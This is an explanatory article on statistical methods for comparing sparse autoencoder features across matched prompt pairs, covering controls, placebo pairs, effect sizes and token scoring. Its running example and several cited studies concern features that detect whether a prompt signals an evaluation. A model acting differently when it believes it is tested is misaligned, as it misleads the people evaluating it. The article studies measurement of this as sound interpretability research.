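# Statistical standards for comparing sparse autoencoder features across matched prompts

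## Sparse autoencoders, features and matched prompts

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes between its input and its output. For language models, much of this work relies on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that rewrite a model's internal state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. To find which features relate to a property of a text, researchers give the model two versions of a prompt that differ in that property and record which features change.

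In a small hypothetical study, a researcher writes 200 matched pairs of prompts, meaning that the two prompts in each pair are written to differ in one chosen respect and to agree in the rest. Both make the same request, but one opens with a sentence saying that the request is part of a test (condition A), and the other opens with a sentence of similar length saying that it comes from a customer (condition B). The researcher runs all 400 prompts through a language model, passes the model's internal states through an SAE with 16,384 features, and finds one, feature F, that is more active on the condition A prompts. In the write-up, the researcher claims that feature F responds to the difference.

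That claim could mean that F's activation is higher on average, that it is higher in most pairs, that F represents the idea of being tested, or that F causes the model to behave differently under test. The same 200 pairs can be good evidence that F's activation is higher on average without being evidence that F causes the change in behavior.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers), and each layer of the network adds its own output to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model with 34 layers and 2,560 entries in each token's vector. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, moves it only from earlier tokens to later ones.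 The two prompts of a pair therefore have identical vectors at every token before the first one that differs. From that token on, the vectors can differ everywhere, including at words the two prompts share.

Single entries of the vector are hard to interpret. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept a direction that is almost, but not exactly, at right angles to the others. An SAE is an attempt to recover such directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe a large public set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models and give the standard formulas. For a vector $x$ at one token, the encoder and the decoder compute

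$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ has one row per feature. Multiplying it by $x$ and adding the bias $b_{enc}$ gives one raw value $z$ per feature, and the rule $\sigma$ turns each raw value into an activation, which is zero or positive. The decoder multiplies each activation by its feature's direction (a column of $W_{dec}$), sums the results and adds a second bias to produce the output $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$. Lee's SAE turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 activations, the same size as in the example above.

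Three rules for $\sigma$ are common:

- ReLU keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.
- TopK keeps the K largest values at each token and sets the rest to zero.
- JumpReLU keeps a value if it exceeds a threshold, which training sets separately for each feature, and otherwise sets it to zero.

The rule affects comparisons between two prompts. Under TopK, a feature can fall to zero because other features grew, even though its own raw value did not change. Under JumpReLU, a very small change in $x$ can move a feature across its threshold, making its activation jump from zero to at least the threshold value.

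Most activations are zero because training penalises the others. McDougall and colleagues minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second counts the non-zero activations, weighted by a constant $\lambda$. (They also use a variant that steers the count towards a chosen target.) An older penalty adds up the activations instead of counting them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used that version on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active at an average token. In Lee's study the average was 10.9 active features out of 16,384 at the final token of the prompt, or about one in 1,500.

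SAEs reconstruct a model's states incompletely (Templeton and colleagues report that theirs explained at least 65% of the variance), so a model can hold information that no feature captures. A feature also does not necessarily have a clear meaning. McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" for the dictionary entry and reserve "feature" for the concept the model supposedly represents. A feature's number is specific to one SAE. For example, the download page for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* set lists an SAE as `layer_12_width_16k_l0_small`, which gives its layer, dictionary size and number of active features. Feature 753 in that SAE has no connection with feature 753 in another SAE, which may not contain a counterpart.

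### What the record looks like

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a study of the data developers use to train models on human preferences, writes $a_{i,t,f}$ for the activation of feature $f$ at token $t$ of example $i$. With matched pairs, the example index splits into a pair and a condition. Here are a few rows with invented numbers:

| Pair | Condition | Token position | Feature | Activation |
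|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (test) | 7 | 2208 | 6.4 |
| 1 | A (test) | 7 | 9417 | 1.1 |
| 1 | A (test) | 8 | 2208 | 3.0 |
| 1 | B (customer) | 7 | 9417 | 1.3 |
| 2 | A (test) | 7 | 2208 | 0.9 |
| 2 | B (customer) | 9 | 2208 | 2.2 |

If each of the 400 prompts has 40 tokens, the full record has about 262 million entries. With ten active features per token, only 160,000 of those entries are above zero. Storing only these entries loses no information, since any missing entry must be zero.

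Many records are shorter still and include only the top-ranked features per token or per prompt. A later edition of the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), lists the five features with the highest activation on "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", including one for the bridge itself and one for the word "bridge" in several languages. Such lists are useful for seeing what is active in a single prompt, but they can mislead in a comparison. A feature that ranks fifth in condition A and sixth in condition B is missing from the top-five list for B, so it appears to have switched off even though its activation may have barely changed.

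To compare prompts, the researcher reduces the token rows to one number per feature and prompt, the prompt score, such as the mean or maximum over tokens. For pair $p$ and one feature, the pair difference is the score in condition A minus the score in condition B, $d_p = s_{p,A} - s_{p,B}$. The mean difference is the average of $d_p$ over all pairs. In the table, feature 2208 rises in pair 1 and falls in pair 2 with either score (if the prompts are equally long), which the mean difference alone would not show.

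### What researchers use the comparisons for

One use of these comparisons is to find features for steering, which means changing a model's output by adding a feature's direction to the model's internal state. In the usual method, described in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), researchers encode examples with and without the target property, compare each feature's average activation in the two groups, and treat the features with the largest differences as candidates.

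Another use is auditing. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave a model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in racially associated names, and the SAE features that differed most had no recognisable connection to race. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, ranked features by how much they differed between evaluation-like and deployment-like prompts and found that most of the top ones tracked formatting. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, ran Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers through a second model and its SAE, and found that the answers were more structured and textbook-like when they stated in the system prompt that Gemini was under evaluation.

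In both auditing studies that compared prompts, the top-ranked features did not represent the property the researchers had varied. Tripathy and Buckmann could still reverse loan decisions by taking the average difference between the model's internal states for the two groups of names and adding it to the model's state, so the state did contain the information. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that the SAE is too small to isolate it.

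### Null hypothesis, p-value, confidence interval, effect size

The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no difference. For feature F, this means that the mean difference is zero across all the pairs the researcher could have written in the same way, not just these 200.

A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from what it predicts as the one observed. The loan decisions in Tripathy and Buckmann's study are a simple example. The model treated both applicants alike in 1,478 of the 1,500 pairs. It approved only the applicant with the White-associated name in 12 pairs, and only the applicant with the Black-associated name in 10. If names made no difference, each of those 22 disagreements would be a fair coin toss. Twenty-two tosses split 11–11 about 17% of the time, and every other split is at least as uneven as 12–10, so p = 0.83,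 the value they report.

A p-value of 0.83 means that these decisions would be unsurprising if names had no effect, but it doesn't prove that names have no effect. Similarly, a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean that the null hypothesis has a 1% chance of being true. Researchers usually call a result significant when p falls below a threshold set in advance, often 0.05.

A confidence interval is a range of values for the true difference that fit the data. A method for computing 95% intervals should produce intervals that contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses one such method, the bootstrap, to compare an SAE-based search method with several baselines. It draws a new sample from its own queries 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the mean difference each time. The middle 95% of those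 differences is the interval. For one baseline, the interval includes zero on four of the tasks, so the data for those tasks are compatible with no gain.

An effect size measures how large a difference is, regardless of the number of prompts. One effect size is the mean difference, in units of activation. Cohen's d divides that difference by a standard deviation, which measures how much the values vary. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) uses Cohen's d to pick features for topic, formality and sentiment. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) instead uses the ratio of the two mean activations. The choice of effect size can change the entire ranking of features. Raw differences favour features with large activations, while ratios favour features that are almost inactive in one condition, even if they activate only weakly in the other.

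Suppose F's differences across 200 pairs have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 3.0. The standard error, which is the expected sampling error of the mean, is $3.0/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.21$. The 95% interval is the mean plus or minus about two standard errors, from 0.18 to 1.02, and p is about 0.005. Cohen's d, calculated here by dividing the mean by the standard deviation of the pair differences, is 0.2. The evidence that the mean difference is above zero is therefore fairly strong, but the difference is small compared with the variation from pair to pair. With 2,000 pairs and the same mean and standard deviation, the p-value would be far smaller, but d would still be 0.2.

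These figures assume that the 200 pairs are independent and that the researcher chose F before looking at the data. In practice, either assumption may be false.

### The choices between the prompts and the claim

The researcher makes a series of decisions before writing that F responds to the difference, and a different decision at almost any point could have led them to report another feature instead.

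1. The wording of the pairs, including whatever else changes along with the intended difference, such as length or tone.
2. The model, the layer and the SAE.
3. The tokens that count. Lee used only the last token of the prompt. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) uses the tokens of the model's answer.
4. The prompt score. A sum over tokens, for example, tends to grow with the length of the prompt.
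5. The quantity under test, which may be the mean difference or the share of pairs in which the feature rises.
6. The unit that counts as one independent observation. Lee's 85 prompts come from 17 philosophical cases in five versions each, and he warns that intervals calculated across prompts overstate how much independent evidence there is.
7. The number of features, layers and scores tried, and whether the same prompts served to choose a feature and to test it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) keeps separate sentence templates and words for the two jobs.
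8. The wording of the claim. "F is higher on average in the test prompts" stays with the measurements. "F detects tests" adds an interpretation. "F makes the model more careful" adds a cause, and Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that differences in activation do not in general determine what happens to the output when someone intervenes on the feature.

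## How matched prompts are built and what they fail to match

The two prompts of a matched pair should differ in one respect, but changing a text's meaning also changes its wording. Words added to say that a request is part of a test, for example, have their own length, position, tone and associations. *Compared to What?* (2026), which measures changes in models' outputs rather than in their features, calls every such edit a compound treatment, a term from causal inference, because the edit combines the property of interest with incidental changes in wording.

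The incidental changes matter a great deal because many SAE features respond to single words. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that in one SAE on layer 8 of GPT-2, a single token could activate 76% of the features. If feature F is more active when a prompt says it is a test, F may respond to the idea of being tested, to the word "test", or to another property such as sentence length. The way the researcher made the pairs determines which of these explanations remain possible.

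### Three ways to make a pair

| Method | What stays the same | What varies along with the intended difference |
|---|---|---|
| Substituting one word in a template | The other words and their order, and also length and position if both words have the same number of tokens | The word's frequency, spelling and other associations, and sometimes the number of tokens |
| Rewriting by a language model | The topic and most of the meaning | Word choice, length, tokenization, position, grammar and tone |
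| Two responses to one prompt | The prompt | Almost everything in the response, including its length, vocabulary, layout and style |

Substitution gives the closest match. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) uses SAEs for five models with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence breaks a grammatical rule. A pair might be "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". But the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, may split "barks" in two and leave "bark" whole, moving every later word by one position. Pairs that differ only in a person's name, like Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage applications, can have the same problem because tokenizers often split rare names.

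Even when two prompts line up token for token, replacing one word also changes the model's state at later tokens. In *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, Merin (2026) made ten copies of each maths question in a set, changing only the last digit of one number. The four models tested give each digit its own token, so the copies lined up exactly. Merin then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the digit from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. After Merin subtracted the average state of the ten copies, the probe was right 79–88% of the time on average in three models and 92–97% in the fourth, compared with 10% for guessing. In the fourth model, a probe could also identify a colour word from an added, irrelevant sentence at least 99% of the time.

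Every token that Merin varied left such a trace. Merin used probes, not SAEs, and a trace may be too weak to change any SAE feature. Still, one should expect any edit, relevant or not, to produce a difference at the end of the prompt.

Longer texts often mention a property in several places, so a one-word swap leaves some mentions unchanged. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) uses a language model to rewrite such texts and filters out rewrites with large, unnecessary additions or deletions. In one example, replacing "homosexuality" with "love" removes the reference to sexual orientation, but the new word is also shorter, more common and more emotional.

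*RATE* (2024) shows how to detect this kind of side effect in a study of reward models, which score a language model's answers. A language model rewrote texts to change their sentiment, then rewrote the results to change it back. If the rewriting had affected only sentiment, the scores would have returned to their original distribution, but they did not. RATE therefore compares the first rewrite with the second instead of with the original. Both texts have then passed through the same rewriting model, so side effects that appear in both directions cancel. SAE comparisons should likewise avoid pairing a human original with a machine rewrite, though side effects that occur only when the model adds the property will remain.

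The match is looser still in *CE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs in which each pair consists of two contrasting stories about the same subject. The benchmark averages each feature's activation over each story and takes the largest absolute difference as a score for the whole SAE. That may be reasonable for comparing SAEs, but the feature with the largest difference could be responding to any word the stories do not share.

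Of the kinds of matched pairs, two responses to the same prompt have the least in common. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) started with maths and science problems that each had a formal solution and a solution by DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long intermediate reasoning. They looked for words that were more frequent in DeepSeek-R1's solutions than in the formal ones, and kept ten that they took to indicate reasoning. They then scored 65,536 SAE features by how strongly each one activated near those words, from two tokens before to three after, compared with everywhere else. From the 200 highest-scoring features, they chose 46 by hand as representing uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

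A feature that only detects such words would also do well on this score. Galichin and colleagues lower the score of features that respond to only a few of the ten words. This penalizes single-word detectors but not a feature that responds to hesitant vocabulary in general.

### Reasoning features that follow words

*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether supposed reasoning features respond to reasoning or to the words that accompany it. One of the SAEs it uses comes from Galichin and colleagues' study.

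The study compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages of general web text, each cut to 64 tokens. The reasoning texts came from either s1K (difficult maths problems with worked reasoning) or General Inquiry (questions on many subjects with explicit reasoning). The prompt score was each feature's maximum activation in a text. The study ranked features by Cohen's d and kept the top 100. Because the texts are not paired, d here is the difference between the two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation of the prompt scores, rather than by the standard deviation of pair differences. The top 100 had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, which is medium to large by the usual conventions.

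For each of these candidates, the researchers found the tokens on which it was most active and inserted a few of them into web text. In the simplest version they added three tokens at the start, scattered them through the text or replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted two- or three-word sequences, or tokens with their usual preceding words. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each feature by the strongest result among eight such strategies:

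| Class | Cohen's d, altered against unaltered text | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | below 0.01 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | below 0.01 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | or 0.05 and above |

The study covers 22 configurations, which vary the model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking measure. Ma and colleagues report that the inserted tokens triggered 45% to 90% of the candidates, meaning they fell into one of the first three classes. That range matches the 14 main configurations, but with the additional models and ranking measures, the share runs from 43% to 96%. The strongest class alone contains 23 to 66 of the 100 candidates in the main configurations.

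With 500 texts per group, a d of 0.2 already gives a p-value of about 0.002, so the classification depends almost entirely on the effect size. The baseline is a more serious weakness. The researchers compared altered text with unaltered text, but not with text containing randomly inserted tokens, so part of the rise could occur with any disruption to the text.

Adding tokens at the start of the text was the most effective strategy for about 70% of the features in one configuration (Gemma 3 12B, layer 22, with s1K). Attention only moves information forwards, so a feature's activation on a "Wait" at the start of a text is the same whatever comes next. When the feature's maximum activation is on that token, the experiment shows that the word is enough to activate the feature, but not that the feature ignores context.

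Mean activations also make the effect look more complete than it was. In the same configuration, the mean rose from 417 in plain web text to 550 with inserted tokens, close to the 558 of real reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 of real reasoning text.

#### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then examined the context-dependent features, up to 20 per configuration. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a feature's top tokens and most strongly activating passages and asked it to guess what pattern the feature responded to. Gemini then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

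- A false positive is a text without reasoning that fits the pattern. It counted if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- A false negative is a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that keeps the meaning but changes the style. It counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five of each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once three of each had succeeded. It then made the final classification of the feature. In the main experiments, it classified none of the 248 features as a genuine reasoning feature.

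Feature 14872 in one of the Gemma 3 4B SAEs was active in passages where someone works through a sum in the first person, such as sharing 17 candies between two children. It was also strongly active on "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated". It was barely active on "Analyzing the task involves splitting 17 candies between 2 kids without breaking any". Gemini classified the feature as responding to first-person planning phrases ("I need", "I should"), whatever the plan is about.

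#### Why sparsity may favour words

The study also includes a theorem that may explain these results. Suppose a model's state during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the presence of "wait", which always lies in the same direction. The other is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next, spread evenly over many directions. An SAE with a penalty on the sum of its activations reduces every activation by a fixed amount and sets those below that amount to zero. The cue remains because it is concentrated in one large value, but nearly all of the many small values that make up the varied part become zero. By the theorem, the share of the varied part that the SAE recovers falls exponentially as the number of directions grows.

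For example, suppose the cue has strength 1, the varied part has total strength 1 spread over 100 directions, and the penalty subtracts 0.3. The cue keeps 0.7 of its strength, so the SAE recovers 49% of its energy (its squared length). A typical value in the varied part is only 0.1, which the penalty reduces to zero, and the SAE recovers about 0.04% of that part's energy.

The theorem assumes that the SAE's dictionary already contains exactly the right directions, all orthogonal, and it does not cover how an SAE learns them. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK but present the whole analysis as motivation rather than proof about real SAEs. By the same argument, if reasoning had its own stable direction, an SAE would keep it.

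#### How strict should the definition be?

Ma and colleagues call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
2. It does not activate on non-reasoning text that merely contains typical phrases such as "therefore".
3. It stays stable when a paraphrase changes the vocabulary, tone or presentation but keeps the logic.

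A critic could object that few features of any kind would pass. A feature for France might weaken when a paraphrase replaces "France" with "the country", but most researchers would still call it a France feature. Words like "therefore" are also evidence of reasoning, so a feature that combines several kinds of evidence should respond to them somewhat.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable too. Working out whether a tyre needs air is arguably a small piece of reasoning. One supposed paraphrase of a reasoning passage begins "Surrounding information allows AI systems to interpret user intent correctly", which states a conclusion and contains no visible steps. If the feature does not activate there, the reason may be that the paraphrase removed the reasoning. The procedure also has no positive control, such as a feature of known meaning that passes all the tests, so it is hard to tell how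 much of the score of zero out of 248 is due to the features and how much is due to a search that nearly always finds counterexamples.

Ma and colleagues accept part of this, saying that their results do not rule out features that mix cues with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features. Their evidence is strong for a narrower claim, that a large difference in a feature's activation between reasoning and non-reasoning text does not show that it is a reasoning feature. Word-driven features can also easily produce a large difference in the comparison they tested, because maths solutions and web pages differ in subject as well as style. Fewer of these features should do so on well-matched pairs, though the study does not measure how many.

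### Features that disappear when a prompt gains an adjective

Researchers also treat a feature switching off as meaningful. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, studied this with phrases that add one adjective at a time, from "This is a shovel" to "This is a yellow shovel" and up to five adjectives. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so one might expect the features active on "shovel" to stay on while new ones switch on.

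They built 200 such sequences and looked only at the tokens of the noun. If $S_0$ is the set of features active on the noun in the base prompt and $S_k$ the set after $k$ adjectives, the lost-feature rate is

$$R_k = \frac{|S_0 \setminus S_k|}{|S_0|}$$

that is, the share of the original features that are no longer active. For the main model, Gemma 3 270M, the rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It depended on depth. Across the models in the study, a single adjective removed relatively few features in early layers, and the rate climbed to a plateau of about 50% in the deeper ones. Going from one adjective to five added roughly another 20 percentage points. The first adjective usually had the largest effect, and each later one removed a smaller share of the features that were active just before it.

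Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE because the number of active features is fixed, as Bolik and colleagues point out. The SAEs for GPT-2 Small, one of their models, use TopK. But the Gemma SAEs also lost features, and they use JumpReLU, which doesn't fix the number of active features. The rate depends only on whether a feature is on or off, so a feature that slipped just below its threshold counts the same as one that fell from a high value.

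Suppose 100 features are active on "shovel" in a deep layer, and adding "yellow" switches off about 50 of them. The edit caused all 50 changes, since nothing else differed between the prompts, but the 50 features may have nothing to do with yellowness. The edit also moved the noun one position later and gave it an adjective, so "old" or "heavy" might have switched off many of the same features. The large effect of the first adjective fits this explanation, although Bolik and colleagues did not compare different adjectives in the same position. Comparing "yellow shovel" with "heavy shovel" would be a better way to study colour, because the noun has one adjective in both prompts.

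### Putting one pair through the controls

Consider the running example about tests and customers. A first attempt at the opening sentences might be:

- **A:** "This request is part of a test."
- **B:** "This request comes from a customer."

If every word and full stop is one token, sentence A has eight tokens and sentence B has seven, so the request that follows, such as "Summarise the report below", starts one position later in condition A. The two sentences also differ in their verb.

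**Equal token length and aligned positions.** Changing A to "This request comes from a test" fixes both problems. Each sentence now has seven tokens, only the sixth differs, and the request occupies the same positions in both prompts. No feature can differ before the sixth token. The researcher has to check the token count with the model's tokenizer, because "customer" could be two tokens. Prompts of equal length can still be misaligned. If A has an extra word near the start and B has one at the end, all the tokens in between are shifted. Length also affects sums and averages over tokens, which the next section covers.

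**Several wordings.** A feature might respond to the particular sentence used, so the researcher writes the contrast in other ways, such as "A grader will score the reply" and "A shopper will read the reply". When Ma and colleagues ranked features in the Gemma 3 models with each of their two reasoning collections, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features appeared in both rankings. *SLAM* (2026), which looks for features of sentence structure, selects them by the size of the mean difference, how evenly it holds up across five subject areas, and the share of pairs in which the feature rises. Only 2–4% of the initial candidates pass this combined filter. New wordings help more than new requests in the same sentence frame, because pairs that share a template are not independent.

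**Placebo pairs.** A placebo pair differs only in something irrelevant to the claim. For example, "This request comes from a colleague" and "This request comes from a customer" differ by one noun in the same position, and neither mentions a test. If F changes as much across these pairs as across the real ones, its change across the real pairs is not evidence that it responds to tests. *Compared to What?* applies this idea to outputs by testing whether a targeted edit has a larger effect than paraphrases that change a similar number of tokens. In one case, this comparison removed the evidence that a model was especially sensitive to a patient's gender. The same method found a clear gender bias in a task of classifying people's occupations from short biographies, so the control does not erase every effect.

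**Cue-matched counterexamples** keep the suspicious word but remove the suspicious meaning. "After her driving test, a customer sent this request" and "After her driving lesson, a customer sent this request" differ in the word "test", but neither says that the request is a test. The grader and shopper pair does the reverse, since it conveys that the request is a test without using the word. In a counterexample, the words that change the meaning have to come before the cue. "This request comes from a test pilot" would be a poor choice because the model has not yet reached "pilot" at the token "test", so every feature has exactly the same activation there as in "This request comes from a test".

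Taken together, the pairs separate several explanations of why F rises:

| Pair | If F follows the word "test" | If F follows the statement that this is a test | If F reacts to any change of noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| from a test / from a customer | rises | rises | changes |
| from a colleague / from a customer | no change | no change | changes |
| driving test / driving lesson | rises | no change | changes |
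| grader will score / shopper will read | no change | rises | changes |

In practice, F may rise a little for a driving test and a lot for an actual one, which suggests that it responds to both the word "test" and the statement. But "grader" and "score" are also cues, so a feature for general exam vocabulary could also rise in every pair except the one with the colleague. Another counterexample could use those words in a text about a school.

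### Subtracting the placebo change

Sometimes a researcher cannot remove a mismatch, for example because the prompts come from an existing dataset. Suppose the first version of the pair has to stay, with "is part of a test" in A and "comes from a customer" in B. A placebo pair can reproduce the mismatch without mentioning a test. For example, "This request is part of a project" and "This request comes from a colleague" have the same change of verb and the same extra token.

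For each request $p$, let $d_p$ be the pair difference in the real pair and $e_p$ the difference in the placebo pair. The difference-in-differences is the average change in real pairs minus the average change in placebo pairs:

$$\text{DiD} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}(d_p - e_p)$$

If the verb and the extra token affect F equally in both kinds of pair, subtraction cancels their effect. The remaining difference is due to the mention of a test or to the word itself, which subtraction cannot separate. The table below shows invented results for 200 requests, based on the figures for feature F from the previous section. The last row assumes $d_p$ and $e_p$ are uncorrelated.

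| | Mean | Standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pairs | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.18 to 1.02 |
| Placebo pairs | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.08 to 0.48 |
| Real minus placebo | 0.4 | 3.6 | −0.10 to 0.90 |

To conclude that F responds to tests and not to the wording, the researcher needs a significant difference between the change in the real pairs and the change in the placebo pairs. The first change is significant and the second is not, but the interval for their difference, in the last row, includes zero. The subtraction adds the noise of the placebo pairs to that of the real ones. With the same mean and standard deviation, the researcher would need a little over 300 requests for the interval to exclude zero. Fewer would be enough if $d_p$ and $e_p$ tend to rise and fall together.

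The placebo pair needs two prompts of its own. If it reuses prompt B, subtracting the placebo difference from the real one cancels B and leaves another real pair: (test − customer) − (colleague − customer) = test − colleague.

Subtracting the average placebo change also has little effect when placebo changes have no consistent direction. Swapping "customer" for "colleague" may raise F in some requests and lower it in others, so the average is near zero even if the individual changes are large. Comparing sizes is more useful in that case, for instance by checking whether the absolute differences in real pairs tend to exceed those in placebo pairs. This can show that F is more sensitive to the real edit, but not whether F rises or falls.

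Finally, the method assumes that effects add up, which can fail in a JumpReLU SAE because of its threshold. Suppose F has a threshold of 4 and a raw value of 2.5 in both "comes from" prompts. Changing the verb adds 1, and mentioning a test adds another 1. In the real pair, the raw value reaches 4.5, so F's activation jumps from 0 to 4.5. In the placebo pair, the raw value reaches only 3.5, so the activation stays at 0. The difference-in-differences is 4.5, and all of it appears to come from the mention of a test, although the verb caused half of the increase in the raw value. Recording the raw values along with the activations would reveal the problem.

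## From token activations to one score per prompt

The method used to combine a feature's token activations into one prompt score can change which condition scores higher. Suppose feature F's activations on four tokens are 6, 0, 0 and 0 in condition A, and 2, 2, 2 and 2 in condition B. The maximum is 4 higher in A, but the mean is 0.5 higher in B. Both results are correct, but the first shows that F reaches a higher peak in A, while the second shows that F is more active per token in B.

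### Layer and SAE

An SAE takes its input from one layer, so a difference in its features may exist only at that layer. Bolik and colleagues found that adding an adjective switches off many of a noun's features. To check whether the lost features had been active earlier in the model, they applied the same SAE to the states at earlier layers. In the main model, the share of lost features that had been active before was low in the early layers, rose to about 60% in the middle ones and then fell again. The check is approximate because an SAE trained on one layer may not work well on another.

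Results for whole texts also depend on the layer. *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, the third part of a series on the discussion forum LessWrong, tests 688 short texts in 241 matched sets on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs at four layers of each model. Most sets express one idea in three forms, such as "8-3", "Eight minus three" and "Three less than eight". In GPT-2 Small, texts on the same topic had similar feature activations at every layer tested. In Gemma 2 9B, this was true only at the last of the four, layer 41 of a 42-layer model, so a study that used only layer 23 would have missed the similarity.

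The SAE can also come from a different model than the one under study. Jiang and colleagues used an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, to compare texts that other models had written. If the texts came from Gemini, for example, a difference in features can support a claim about Gemini's answers, such as that they are more structured under one system prompt. It isn't evidence about Gemini's internal states, because the activations come from Llama.

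### Which tokens count

| Tokens in the score | Claim it can support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt | F is more active over the prompt as a whole | The changed word may account for the entire difference |
| Changed word | F is more active at the word itself | A feature for that one word would give the same result |
| Shared words after the change | F responds differently to the same words because of what came before | Almost any earlier edit leaves some trace |
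| Last token of the prompt | The difference is present when the model begins its answer | F may have been active only earlier |
| Response | F is more active while the model writes its answer | The two answers contain different words |

In the aligned pair from the previous section, "This request comes from a test" and "This request comes from a customer", only the sixth token differs, and the request begins at the eighth. A score over the request leaves out the word "test", so a feature active only on that word scores zero. This is an easy but partial control for features that respond to particular words, because attention can copy information about the word to later tokens. The researcher can report two scores, one for the sixth token and one for the request. If F rises only at the sixth token, a claim that F affects how the model processes the request has little support.

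Scoring only the changed word is harder when the words being compared have different numbers of tokens. Bolik and colleagues, for example, counted a feature as active on a noun if it was active on any of the noun's tokens. Under this rule, a three-token noun has three chances to activate each feature instead of one. If condition A uses rare names and condition B uses common ones, A may have more active features only because its names are split into more tokens.

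Using each feature's activation at the last token as its score avoids the problems of prompt length and word identity. In a chat model, the last token is usually part of the marker that opens the model's turn, which is the same in both conditions. But very few features are active on any single token, so most will have a pair difference of exactly zero, including many that differed a few tokens earlier.

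When the score covers the response, a feature's score can differ between two matched prompts because the model is in a different state or because it wrote different words. Giving the model the same fixed response after both prompts rules out different wording, so any remaining difference comes from the prompt. However, the model may then be processing an answer it would not have written.

### Mean, maximum, sum and share

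For activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on the chosen tokens, the common prompt scores are the mean $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t a_t$, the maximum $\max_t a_t$, the sum $\sum_t a_t$, and the share of tokens with $a_t > 0$. In the table, F's activation is 5 on every token where it is active.

| Score | Claim it suits | 1 active token of 10 | 1 active token of 20 | 2 active tokens of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | F is more active per token | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
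| Maximum | F is strongly active somewhere | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Sum | F has more activation in total | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Share | F is active on more of the text | 10% | 5% | 10% |

If a prompt mentions the property once, doubling its length with irrelevant words halves the mean activation but doesn't change the maximum or the sum. If the property runs through the whole text, as with a formal tone, doubling the length doubles the sum and leaves the mean unchanged. So whether length affects a score depends on whether the feature activates in one place or throughout the text.

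The maximum is less safe than the table suggests, because longer texts have more chances of an unusually high value. Suppose a feature has a 2% chance of activating on each token, independently of the other tokens. The probability that it activates at least once is $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18\%$ in a text of 10 tokens and 33% in a text of 20. Jiang and colleagues' method takes each feature's maximum over a document, records only whether it is above zero, and compares the share of documents in which the feature is active. If one model writes longer answers, many features will therefore appear in more of its documents. The researchers did use a language model to check whether each answer had the proposed property, and they say that methods of combining activations still need better benchmarking.

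The mean equals the share of active tokens multiplied by the average activation on those tokens, so different patterns can produce the same value. If feature F's mean difference of 0.6 comes from averages over 40 tokens, the total difference is 24 units of activation per prompt. F could rise by 24 on the word "test", which would fit a word detector, or by 1 on each of 24 later tokens, which would fit a lasting change in the model's state. Reporting the share of active tokens along with the mean, or plotting the difference at each position, would distinguish these patterns.

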